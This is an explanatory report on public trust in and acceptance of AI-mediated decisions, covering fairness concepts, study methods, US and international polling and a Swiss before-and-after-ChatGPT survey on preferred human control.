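# Public trust in AI decisions: what surveys find, and what makes people accept or refuse them

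## What trust, acceptance and fairness mean, and how they are studied

Psychologists, political scientists, computer scientists and polling organisations study public trust in AI decisions, asking how far people are willing to depend on artificial intelligence and why many object to AI-mediated decisions. An AI-mediated decision is a decision about a person that an AI system makes, recommends or ranks. Common examples involve loans, job applications and university places. Most of the research is recent. Of the 251 studies from 2011 to 2025 reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), more than half dated from 2023 or 2024. The review also notes that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words mean different things.

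### A refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts whether consumers will repay. SCHUFA groups each person with others who have similar characteristics, assumes the person will behave as the group has, and expresses the result as a probability, called the score. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

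These facts come from *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score itself counts as an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. The judgment refers to mathematical and statistical procedures and does not mention AI, but someone whose lender uses a machine-learning model is in much the same position.

Trust in AI is a willingness to depend on an AI system, and so to risk harm from it, because one expects it to do well. Acceptance is a willingness to let an organisation use AI for a given decision, or to go along with what the AI decides. Reliance is actually using or following an AI's output, whatever one says about trusting it. OQ did not accept her result; she complained to the data protection authority and then went to court. Another applicant might think the score accurate and still object to the use of a secret formula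 to decide who can borrow. Someone who distrusts the score may apply for the loan anyway, because the next lender buys its scores from the same company.

In OQ's case it was the lender who relied on the score, which is typical. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, illustrates reliance with a physician who accepts the predictions of a medical AI. The patient does not rely on the system in that sense, but can accept or refuse the arrangement.

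Many people use AI without trusting it. In March 2026, 51% of US adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had used AI tools to research topics that interested them, up from 37% in April 2025 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, barely changed from the year before. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) heard one reason for the gap when they interviewed eight computer science graduate students for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*. One student said of AI, "It's terrible at math", and also, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The students trusted their teaching assistants more but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but it is plausible that these students judged AI by its accuracy and used it because it was private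 and always available.

Conversely, people may claim to trust a system and then behave as if they do not, according to *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) (XAI is short for explainable AI). For this reason Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Relying on an AI well means following its advice when the advice is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and they add that neither a high trust score nor frequent agreement with the AI shows that people do this.

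People can also believe that an AI is accurate but not want it to decide alone. Quinnipiac's pollsters asked what respondents would prefer if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Just 3% would rely solely on the AI, 14% solely on a human, and 81% on both together. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of low trust. He may be right, but respondents who accepted that the AI was more accurate must have wanted a human involved for some other reason, such as having someone to answer for a mistake. Others may not have believed the premise, and one question cannot separate the two groups.

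Algorithm aversion means preferring a human decision-maker to an algorithm that does as well or better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in a 2015 paper on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Algorithm appreciation, which Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described in 2019, is the opposite pattern of giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. The condition "as well or better" matters because people may reject a score for being inaccurate, whatever they feel about algorithms. OQ, for example, thought SCHUFA held false data about her. Pal and colleagues use "appreciation" more loosely, to mean uncritical over-reliance. Over-reliance is always a mistake, but giving extra weight to an algorithm that is better than a person is sensible.

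### Four kinds of justice

Organisational psychologists studied how employees and litigants react to decisions about them long before lenders used machine learning. An early result was that people can lose out from a decision and still think it fair. Fairness is therefore distinct from outcome favourability, which is whether the result is good for the person judging it. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) applied four kinds of perceived justice from this research to automated decisions.

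In a second loan case, described in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) alleged several kinds of wrongdoing by Earnest Operations, a company that used AI models to decide who got student loans and on what terms. Earnest settled, so these remain allegations.

- **Distributive justice** is how fair people find the outcome, that is, who gets what. Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and the office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.
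- **Procedural justice** is how fair people find the way the decision was reached: whether the rules are consistent, the information accurate, and errors open to correction. The office objected to a "Knockout Rule" that automatically denied applications on the basis of immigration status.
- **Informational justice** concerns the explanation, and whether it is candid and thorough. Earnest allegedly sent inaccurate refusal notices, which left applicants unable to understand their own creditworthiness. OQ ran into a similar problem when SCHUFA invoked trade secrecy.
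- **Interpersonal justice**, which Binns and colleagues call interactional, is whether the decision-maker treats the person with dignity and respect. The Massachusetts allegations have no clear example of it, but the complaint in the title of the Binns paper, about reducing a human being to a percentage, is exactly of this kind.

The four kinds of fairness overlap. Earlier research on human decision-makers found that a thorough explanation helps people judge the procedure, and that people who think the procedure is fair are more likely to think the outcome is fair too. Researchers also measure fairness in different ways, so results are hard to compare, and "people found the algorithm unfair" can mean different things in two papers. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, lists an experiment by Min Kyung Lee that measured only procedural fairness,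 with a single question on a seven-point scale, and a study by Binns and colleagues that measured all four kinds with several questions.

### From fairness to use

Many researchers argue that lenders and governments have a practical reason, beyond ethics, to care whether people find their AI fair. They propose a causal chain in which finding an AI's decisions fair leads people to trust the system, trust leads them to accept its decisions, and acceptance leads them to intend to use it, or submit to it, in future. The last links come from the Technology Acceptance Model, a 1980s theory about why office workers take up new software, to which later researchers added trust and fairness.

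The chain is a hypothesis. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Resource Allocation* that "we assumed a causal sequence". The assumption is reasonable, but other orders are just as easy to imagine. A person may judge a system's decisions fairer because they already trust it. A person who has just received good news may rate everything about the system higher, without one rating causing another. And the students who relied on AI they distrusted skipped the trust step.

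### What each kind of study can show

Nearly 60% of the work that Biały and colleagues reviewed consisted of surveys, and 12.4% of survey experiments. An opinion poll can show how common a view is in a population if the pollster uses a probability sample, which means recruiting people at random from the whole population instead of relying on volunteers. Quinnipiac's staff dialled random telephone numbers and interviewed 1,397 adults, for a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Repeating a poll also shows how views change, but not why people hold them. In the Quinnipiac data, 32% of adults without a four-year college degree said they can hardly ever trust information from AI, compared with 19% of those with one. Education may build trust, graduates may hold jobs in which they see AI perform well, or something about income may explain both education and trust. The poll results are equally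 consistent with all three explanations.

Vignette experiments can establish a cause by randomly giving people different versions of a short scenario and comparing their judgements. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2020 experiment on online workers, each participant read that an algorithm had processed their work history and that they had either passed or failed a qualification test. Because the versions were assigned at random, any difference in average fairness ratings too large to be due to chance must come from the test result they read about.

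Binns and colleagues conceded that fictional scenarios may lack the realism of surveys among people who have lived through such decisions, and Esch and colleagues note that their own participants knew the AI's decisions would not affect them. A vignette shows that a feature can change what people say, but does not by itself show how much it would change what they do when a decision affects them.

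In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features all vary at random. A respondent might see two clinics, one where an AI reads scans with 95% accuracy and a doctor can overrule it, and one where a doctor reads them alone with 90% accuracy and the wait is a month longer. From thousands of such choices, the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects an option's chance of being chosen, and so what people would give up to have a human involved. A vignette that changes one thing at a time cannot show that trade-off. The choices are still hypothetical, and the estimates depend on the options offered. If every clinic has a doctor who can overrule the AI, the researcher cannot estimate how much people value that.

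In experiments with real money, participants' choices affect what they earn. A participant who claims to be happy with an AI dividing a sum between two players can be asked to let it divide their own earnings. People who made the claim only to sound reasonable tend to refuse. But the sums are usually small, and people may respond differently when an AI decides on their mortgage.

Records of behaviour, such as loan applications, purchases or donations, capture choices with real stakes, made by people with no interviewer to impress. But unless the AI was introduced at random, or in some branches before others, a researcher cannot easily separate its effect from that of everything else that changed at the time. People may also go along with a system without accepting it. A bank's records would show that OQ applied for a loan under automated scoring, and a careless analyst could count her as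 a satisfied customer.

### Why a measured mediator is weaker evidence

Much of the evidence that fairness leads to acceptance comes from studies that measure fairness without controlling it, which makes it hard to tell whether fairness is the cause. These studies treat fairness as a mediator, a measured variable through which a cause is thought to work. In one such experiment, Esch and colleagues told 929 adults in Germany that an AI would allocate work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants got the option they wanted in a randomly chosen half of their scenarios. After each scenario, they filled in one questionnaire on fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system again.

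A favourable outcome raised all these ratings, and because outcomes were assigned at random, the outcome caused the rise. The fairness ratings were not assigned at random, and people who give high ones differ from people who give low ones in ways that may also affect acceptance.

A made-up example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that a favourable outcome raises fairness ratings by one point and acceptance by one point, and that fairness has no influence on acceptance whatever. Suppose also that people differ in their general warmth towards technology, W, which feeds into both answers:

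fairness = outcome + W + noise
acceptance = outcome + W + other noise

Here the outcome is 1 if favourable and 0 if not. To estimate how much of its effect on acceptance comes through fairness, an analyst will usually regress acceptance on outcome and fairness together. If W and the noise in the fairness rating have equal variance, the coefficient on fairness is 0.5, because W accounts for half of the variation in fairness among people with the same outcome. The analyst multiplies this by the one-point effect of the outcome on fairness and concludes that half of the rise in acceptance came through fairness, when none of it did. Randomising the outcome does not remove this error, because W still varies among the people within each group.

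The German data also show that how mechanical or human participants thought the task was changed the effect of a good outcome on acceptance, but not its effect on trust. If outcomes affected acceptance only through trust, the two effects should have changed together. The trust scale had just two questions, so this suggests, but does not establish, that a simple chain from outcome to trust to acceptance is wrong.

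Manipulating the supposed mediator itself gives better evidence, and the 2020 experiment did something close to this. Besides the pass or fail, it randomly varied what participants read about the algorithm's errors. In one version the algorithm was wrong about 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women, and in the other about 6.4% of men and 6.3% of women. Whether the participant personally gained was thus independent of whether the algorithm treated groups alike, so a difference between the two versions cannot come from W. It can still come from something other than fairness, because an algorithm that errs four times as often on women may also strike readers as badly built. Ruling that out would require a further version in which the algorithm is just as unreliable for everyone.

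## How much people say they trust AI

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026 for the statistics website Our World in Data. In every survey, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Estimates of how many Americans trust AI range from about a fifth to a half, mostly because pollsters word the question differently.

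### Five American surveys

Roser kept only probability samples. Quinnipiac polled by telephone, and the other four pollsters used online panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses.

Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation in Washington, has asked its question the longest. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly survey with Bentley University, covers whether people think AI does more harm than good. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked what impact people think AI will have on the United States over the next ten years.

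| Survey and 2026 dates | Adults | What people judged | Negative | Equal | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Concern against excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup-Bentley, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
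| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Harm or good in "your day-to-day life" | 55% | not offered | 34% |

Ipsos ran the fifth survey for ABC News and *The Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October, with 2,545 adults. Of these, 17% called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% an "extremely good" one.

None of these questions measures trust. A person can worry about what AI will do to the country and still rely on it for tax advice, or be excited about AI in medicine and distrust what chatbots write. The surveys do show the general public mood in which people encounter decisions involving AI.

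### How the wording moves the answer

Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% did. Another 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34% expected AI to do more good than harm. The middle option may not explain the whole difference, because Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac asked about effects.

Two other surveys asked nearly the same question but offered different answers. In November 2025 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Of these, 37% expected it to be better, 54% expected it to be worse, and 9% thought AI would not make much difference. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, but also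 let them answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". In that survey, 16% were positive, 40% were negative, 31% chose the equal answer, and 13% were unsure. The positive share was 21 points lower than in NORC's survey, and the negative share was 14 points lower.

Gallup and Quinnipiac can be compared in the same way, since both asked about harm and good but only Gallup offered "equal amounts" as an answer. If the two samples would have answered alike given the same options, the 52% in Gallup's middle would have split into 25 points for more good, 16 for more harm and 11 with no opinion, which are the differences between the two polls' figures. In both pairs, the middle option seems to draw more people from the positive side than from the negative side. Roser correctly notes that Pew's negative answers outnumber the positive by more than five to one, but the ratio is about 1.6 to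 one in Quinnipiac's poll and 1.5 to one in NORC's. Americans lean against AI under any wording, but how strongly depends heavily on whether they are offered a middle option.

Answers also depend on whose life the question is about. Pew's February respondents were a good deal more hopeful about AI's impact on themselves than on society, with 23% expecting a positive impact on themselves and 31% a negative one. Some of Quinnipiac's 34% probably comes from the phrase "day-to-day life". When Quinnipiac asked the same people about specific areas, the share expecting more good was 27% for education and 43% for health care.

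Questions that ask only about the strength of one feeling produce the most alarming numbers. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about excitement and concern separately, 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is a risk, but "somewhat concerned" is a mild answer that a person might give about something they had never worried about before the interviewer called.

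Wording matters as much for trust itself. NORC found that 50% have some or a lot of trust in information from AI, far above the 21% who told Quinnipiac that they trust it most or almost all of the time. The surveys were only four months apart, so a collapse in trust is an unlikely explanation. The answer options are:

| Quinnipiac: how much of the time AI can be trusted | | NORC: how much people trust AI's information | |
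|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all of the time | 3% | A lot | 5% |
| Most of the time | 18% | Some | 45% |
| Only some of the time | 49% | Not much | 31% |
| Hardly ever | 27% | None at all | 19% |

Someone who finds a chatbot useful but checks what it writes could easily choose "some" in one survey and "only some of the time" in the other. NORC would count that person among the trusting half, while Quinnipiac would count them among the 76% who trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time. If Quinnipiac counted "only some of the time" as trust, its trusting share would be 70% instead of 21%. Both surveys are consistent with a public in which very few trust AI a great deal, a fifth to a quarter trust it hardly or not at all, and most fall in between.

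### Sampling error, and why opt-in polls can be far worse

Chance explains little of the differences above. When a pollster draws n people at random and a share p gives some answer, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). For Pew's 52% of 3,488 adults:

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 3,488) ≈ 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points. If Pew drew many such samples, about 95% of them would give a figure within 1.7 points of the true one.

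Pew publishes a margin of 1.8 points, slightly larger than its sample size alone would give, because pollsters weight their data. If a sample has too few young men, the pollster counts each young man's answer more than once, so a few people's answers can strongly affect the result. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance. Annenberg's is 1.67, so its 1,320 interviews give about as much information as 790 from a simple random sample, and its margin grows from 2.7 points to 3.5.

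A change between two surveys has a wider margin of error than either survey alone, because both contain error. Pew found that 50% of 5,023 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, and 52% were in 2026. The margin on that difference is about 2.2 points before weighting, so the two-point rise could easily be noise. Margins are wider for small groups. Annenberg interviewed 213 adults under 30 in the summer, which gives a margin of almost 9 points at the same design effect. The share of adults under 30 who expected a negative impact fell from 53% in the spring to 47% in the summer, but that drop is too small to show that opinion changed.

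The formula assumes that the pollster chose the respondents at random. In an opt-in poll the respondents choose themselves, and the formula doesn't measure how unusual they are. Roser left such polls out of his comparison and cites one in which a fifth of the respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, only 3% of that age group agreed.

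NORC's data suggest how self-selection could distort a poll about AI. Only 20% of adults who never use AI in their personal lives have some or a lot of trust in its information, against roughly 68% of everyone else. Never-users were 38% of NORC's sample. If they made up only 10% of respondents to an opt-in web poll, measured trust would be about 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 68, or 63%, when the real figure is 50%. A larger sample would not reduce this 13-point error. Weighting by age and sex would remove it only if that happened to restore never-users to their true share of the population, and a pollster who weights only by age and sex cannot tell whether it has.

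Pollsters that recruit at random know whom they invited, but their surveys are still imperfect because many people ignore the invitation letter. The published margin of error doesn't account for that either.

### From 2021 to 2026

Pew's question gives the best record of how opinion has changed. The table shows the percentage of people who were more concerned than excited about AI, overall and by age.

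| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Almost all the overall change came between December 2022 and August 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. Pew used identical wording in those two surveys, so a change in wording did not cause the jump. In 2021 Pew had given people a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". It switched to "artificial intelligence (AI)" in 2022, but the result hardly moved.

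The jump in concern may be due to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, but a yearly poll cannot prove it. The share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 33% in the summer of 2023 to 47% in June 2025, while overall concern stayed where it was. This does not fit the idea that people worry more the more they hear. Perhaps ChatGPT caused a one-time rise by changing what people thought AI was. When Pew asked in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction.

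In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, stayed at 31% in 2025, and rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup attributed most of the 2024 fall to people over 30, and Pew's figures for people over 50 also fell in those years, though more gently. The 2026 rise is too large to be sampling error, since each survey had over 3,000 people. Quinnipiac also found a rise, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Seven of those 11 points match a fall in the share with no opinion, and the other four match a fall in the share expecting more good.

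Quinnipiac found that trust in what AI writes stayed at about 21% over those 11 months, even as Americans became more pessimistic about what AI would do to them. These are evidently separate attitudes, so a poll about one is a poor guide to the other.

A steady national figure can also hide changes in individual answers. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Some of this shifting comes from people picking a neighbouring option the second time without having changed their minds. Still, many Americans do not seem to hold a fixed opinion on AI's impact.

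### Age, party, sex and education

Young adults are no longer less worried about AI than older adults. In 2023, adults aged 50 to 64 were 17 points more likely than adults under 30 to be more concerned than excited about AI, but by 2026 they were 8 points less likely. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years, while concern among those under 30 has kept rising. Gallup found a similar shift among adults under 30, 47% of whom think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

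Expected job losses may explain why adults under 30 have become warier of AI. McClain and Park report that 73% of them expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. But expecting job losses in general cannot be enough to make people warier, because adults aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect them, going from 69% to 72%, while their concern about AI fell by nine points over the same two years. Job losses may matter more to someone who has yet to find a first job than to someone ten years from a pension, though Pew's data can neither confirm nor rule this out.

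How older people compare with younger ones still depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, the over-65s were the most concerned group, at 59%. In Annenberg's, they were the least pessimistic, with 30% expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 47% of the under-30s. Many older people may feel uneasy about AI in their daily lives without expecting it to do the country much harm, or they may not know what to expect, since 12% told Annenberg they were unsure. Quinnipiac found that young adults trusted AI's information more, with 26% of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) trusting it most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers. NORC found no such pattern. In its survey, people aged 30 to 44 were the least trusting, at 42%, and every other group was at 50% or more.

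Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties were level in 2025, and in June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned. Democrats may have become warier about who would govern AI after the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025. The shift has not produced a partisan gap in trust. In Quinnipiac's polling, 19% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said they trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, even though 49% of Democrats and only 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI.

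Women are more negative than men about AI on almost every measure. Quinnipiac found that 42% of men and 26% of women expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. The gap in trust is smaller, at 24% of men and 17% of women in Quinnipiac's poll, and 54% and 46% in NORC's. NORC links this gap to women's lower use of AI. Some or a lot of trust was reported by 80% of daily users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use AI. NORC interprets this as evidence that familiarity builds confidence. But people who distrust AI have little reason to start using it, so the figures could look the same if trust led to use and use had no effect on trust.

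Education appears to matter much more in NORC's survey than in Quinnipiac's because the figures count different levels of trust. NORC found that 61% of people with a bachelor's degree have some or a lot of trust in AI's information, against 41% of those with a high school education or less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 22% of graduates and 19% of non-graduates trust AI most or almost all of the time. Including those who answered "only some of the time" raises the totals to 80% and 63%, a gap of 17 points, close to NORC's 20. Graduates are therefore much more likely to have at least some trust in AI, but only slightly more likely to trust it most of the time.

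### Trust around the world

In the largest international study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The study was a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Its results predate the American figures for 2026, and opinion in the United States has soured since.

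*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), by the same team, reports that 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems. The survey question comes closer than any American poll to measuring trust as a willingness to depend on AI, because it covers both relying on a system's output and sharing the information the system needs. The researchers gave everyone a definition of AI, then randomly assigned each person to answer about one of four kinds: generative AI such as ChatGPT, healthcare AI that informs diagnosis and treatment, human resources AI that informs hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The 46% therefore combines answers about quite different systems.

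The figure also treats small countries as the equals of large ones, as a little arithmetic shows. The researchers found that 39% of people in advanced economies were willing to trust AI, and 57% in emerging economies. Under the International Monetary Fund's classification, which they used, 30 of the 47 countries are advanced and 17 emerging. If every country counts the same, the average is

(30 × 39 + 17 × 57) / 47 ≈ 45.5

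which matches the published 46% to within rounding. Each country contributed about a thousand people on average, so Estonia has roughly as much influence on the total as India. If the researchers had weighted by population, China and India would have dominated, and the total would probably have been above half. "Less than half of people globally" is a statement about the average country in the sample.

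In all 47 countries, people rated AI's technical ability above its safety and its effects on society. Their feelings about AI were mixed, with 68% optimistic and 61% worried. In advanced economies, 38% thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 37% thought the opposite, and the rest saw a balance. In emerging economies, half thought the benefits outweigh the risks.

Gillespie's team ran a similar survey in 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Trust in AI has fallen there since then, according to IT-Online's report on the study. The researchers drew a fresh sample each time, so the surveys don't track changes in particular people.

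Surveys by the polling company Ipsos seem to show the opposite. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, presents Ipsos's results from 2022 to 2025. The last survey, in March and April 2025, covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. The share agreeing that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025 it rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain, all of which are among the 17 countries where Gillespie's team compared trust over time. Both results can be true, because someone who has used a chatbot for two years may be surer that it is useful and also more familiar with its mistakes. Nervousness rose too, by 2 points to 52% in the year to 2025, and by 14 points in India.

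### Why trust is higher in emerging economies

Gillespie thinks the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies probably exists because AI offers people in poorer countries more, relative to what they had before, and matters more for economic development there. In support, 82% of people in emerging economies report benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. But people who already trust AI may notice its benefits more readily, and a single survey cannot show which came first. The explanation also fits some rich countries badly. Trust is comparatively high in Norway, Switzerland and Singapore, where people generally already have decent access to doctors and banks.

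Knowledge may also help explain why trust differs between emerging and advanced economies. In emerging economies 64% report a good level of AI literacy and 50% have had some training, compared with 46% and 32% in advanced economies. In a Quinnipiac poll of Americans, 25% of those who say they know a great deal about AI trust its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who say they know hardly anything. But half of the first group are very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of the second. Gallup found that the share of Americans who see more harm than good in AI rose by eight points between 2024 and 2026, even as the share calling themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it rose from 64% to 70%. All these surveys rely on people's own ratings of their knowledge, which may partly reflect confidence.

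Some of the gap may come from how the researchers found their respondents. In a country where many people are offline, an online survey reaches only those who are connected. The AI Index notes that the respondents in Nigeria were more urban and more educated than Nigerians in general. The gap remained after Gillespie's team controlled for age and education, but sampling could still explain part of it, because Nigerian graduates who fill in online surveys may differ from those who do not.

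There is evidence that the online samples are unusual. In the Melbourne data, 80% of respondents in emerging economies use AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. But the AI Index's population-level data show that AI use rises with a country's income per head. If the samples from poorer countries contain far too many AI users, they probably overstate trust too, as in the opt-in example above, where missing never-users added 13 points. Removing most of the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies would take an error of about that size. That is a worst case, and the American link between use and trust may not hold in India or Egypt.

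People in some countries may also be more likely to agree with whatever a survey says, a habit researchers call acquiescence. This could inflate Ipsos's figures, because Ipsos asks people whether they agree or disagree with statements. But people who agreed with everything would say that AI makes them nervous as well as excited. In China and Indonesia, the two countries where Ipsos found the most excitement, fewer than half say AI makes them nervous. Acquiescence cannot produce that pattern, so at least some of the enthusiasm among the people Ipsos can reach in those countries is real.

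## Which decisions people will leave to AI

Americans use AI much more than they did two years ago, but few would let it make important decisions about people on its own. In the National AI Opinion Monitor, a recurring survey by Rutgers University, 72% of respondents in the summer of 2026 had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. Yet according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% want AI kept out entirely.

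The researchers describe the most permissive answer as allowing AI to "make the final call without human supervision". For hiring, 34% chose to let AI assist without making the final call, and 26% chose this for parole. The shares for parole add up to less than 90%, so if each person gave one answer, more than a tenth of respondents were unsure or preferred some other arrangement.

The sample of 5,154 adults was large, but it was not a probability sample. PureSpectrum, a market research company, recruited people online between 5 July and 1 August and filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers then weighted the answers by those characteristics and by education, type of area and internet use. Weighting by internet use reduces the bias from surveying online volunteers, but they may still use AI more than other internet users. If the survey's estimate is off, the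 true share who want no AI in these decisions is probably higher.

In the same survey, 48% of daily AI users said they were worried about AI, and 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use it. About three-quarters of all respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to tell people when AI evaluates them or makes decisions about them.

### A Swiss survey before and after ChatGPT

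An older Swiss survey is the best source for finer detail on how much control people want a human to keep. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, put the same questions to 1,514 adults in January and February 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to 1,488 in July and August 2023, after the release. A polling company set quotas for age, gender and language region, and also weighted the results by education and political orientation. Respondents first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions, and were asked not to think of the Terminator films.

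Respondents considered seven decisions:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium from someone's claims history
- granting a loan on the basis of credit history
- diagnosing a patient from medical data
- choosing whom to interview for a job from their CVs
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

For each decision, respondents rated how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system", on a five-point scale. They then chose the best way to make the decision from four levels of human control. The table shows their answers to the second question, averaged over the seven decisions.

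| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, but a human always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Support for keeping AI out entirely rose by 7.5 points, and support for letting AI decide under human supervision fell by about half as much. On the first question, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, while "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. The answers in between each moved by less than two points. Including milder objections, opposition rose from 47% to 52%, so the main change was that more people objected outright.

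In both years about two-thirds or more of the answers favoured some mixture of human and AI. That share may be slightly inflated, since two of the four options described a mixture and people tend to choose middle options, as they did in the American polls. The choice between the two mixtures is more informative, because it shows that people care whether the human or the AI makes the decision. In 2023, 41% wanted a human to decide with AI's advice, and 26% wanted AI to decide with a human checking.

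The same respondents were also much more likely to call an AI decision acceptable than to prefer it. In 2023, 31.5% of answers rated an AI decision "rather" or "definitely" acceptable, but only 6.7% named AI alone as the best arrangement. So in at least 24.8% of answers, the respondent accepted a decision by AI but preferred to have a human involved. A company that asks customers whether they would accept an automated decision will therefore find much more support for automation than one that asks what they want.

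Acceptance varied greatly by decision. Releasing prisoners, ending therapy and choosing job candidates were the least accepted uses both times. In 2023, about 40% of people wanted only humans involved in those three decisions and in medical diagnosis. About 3% thought AI should be able to end a therapy without human oversight, whereas around 40% found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news. People also came to want more human control over decisions they had been fairly relaxed about. On a scale where higher scores mean more human control, the average rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans.

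### Did ChatGPT cause the drop?

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the Swiss results. For two random samples of this size, the margin of error on the change in "not acceptable at all" would be about

1.96 × √(0.239 × 0.761 / 1,514 + 0.301 × 0.699 / 1,488) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points, and the change was 6.2 points. Weighting would widen the margin, but averaging over seven decisions would narrow it.

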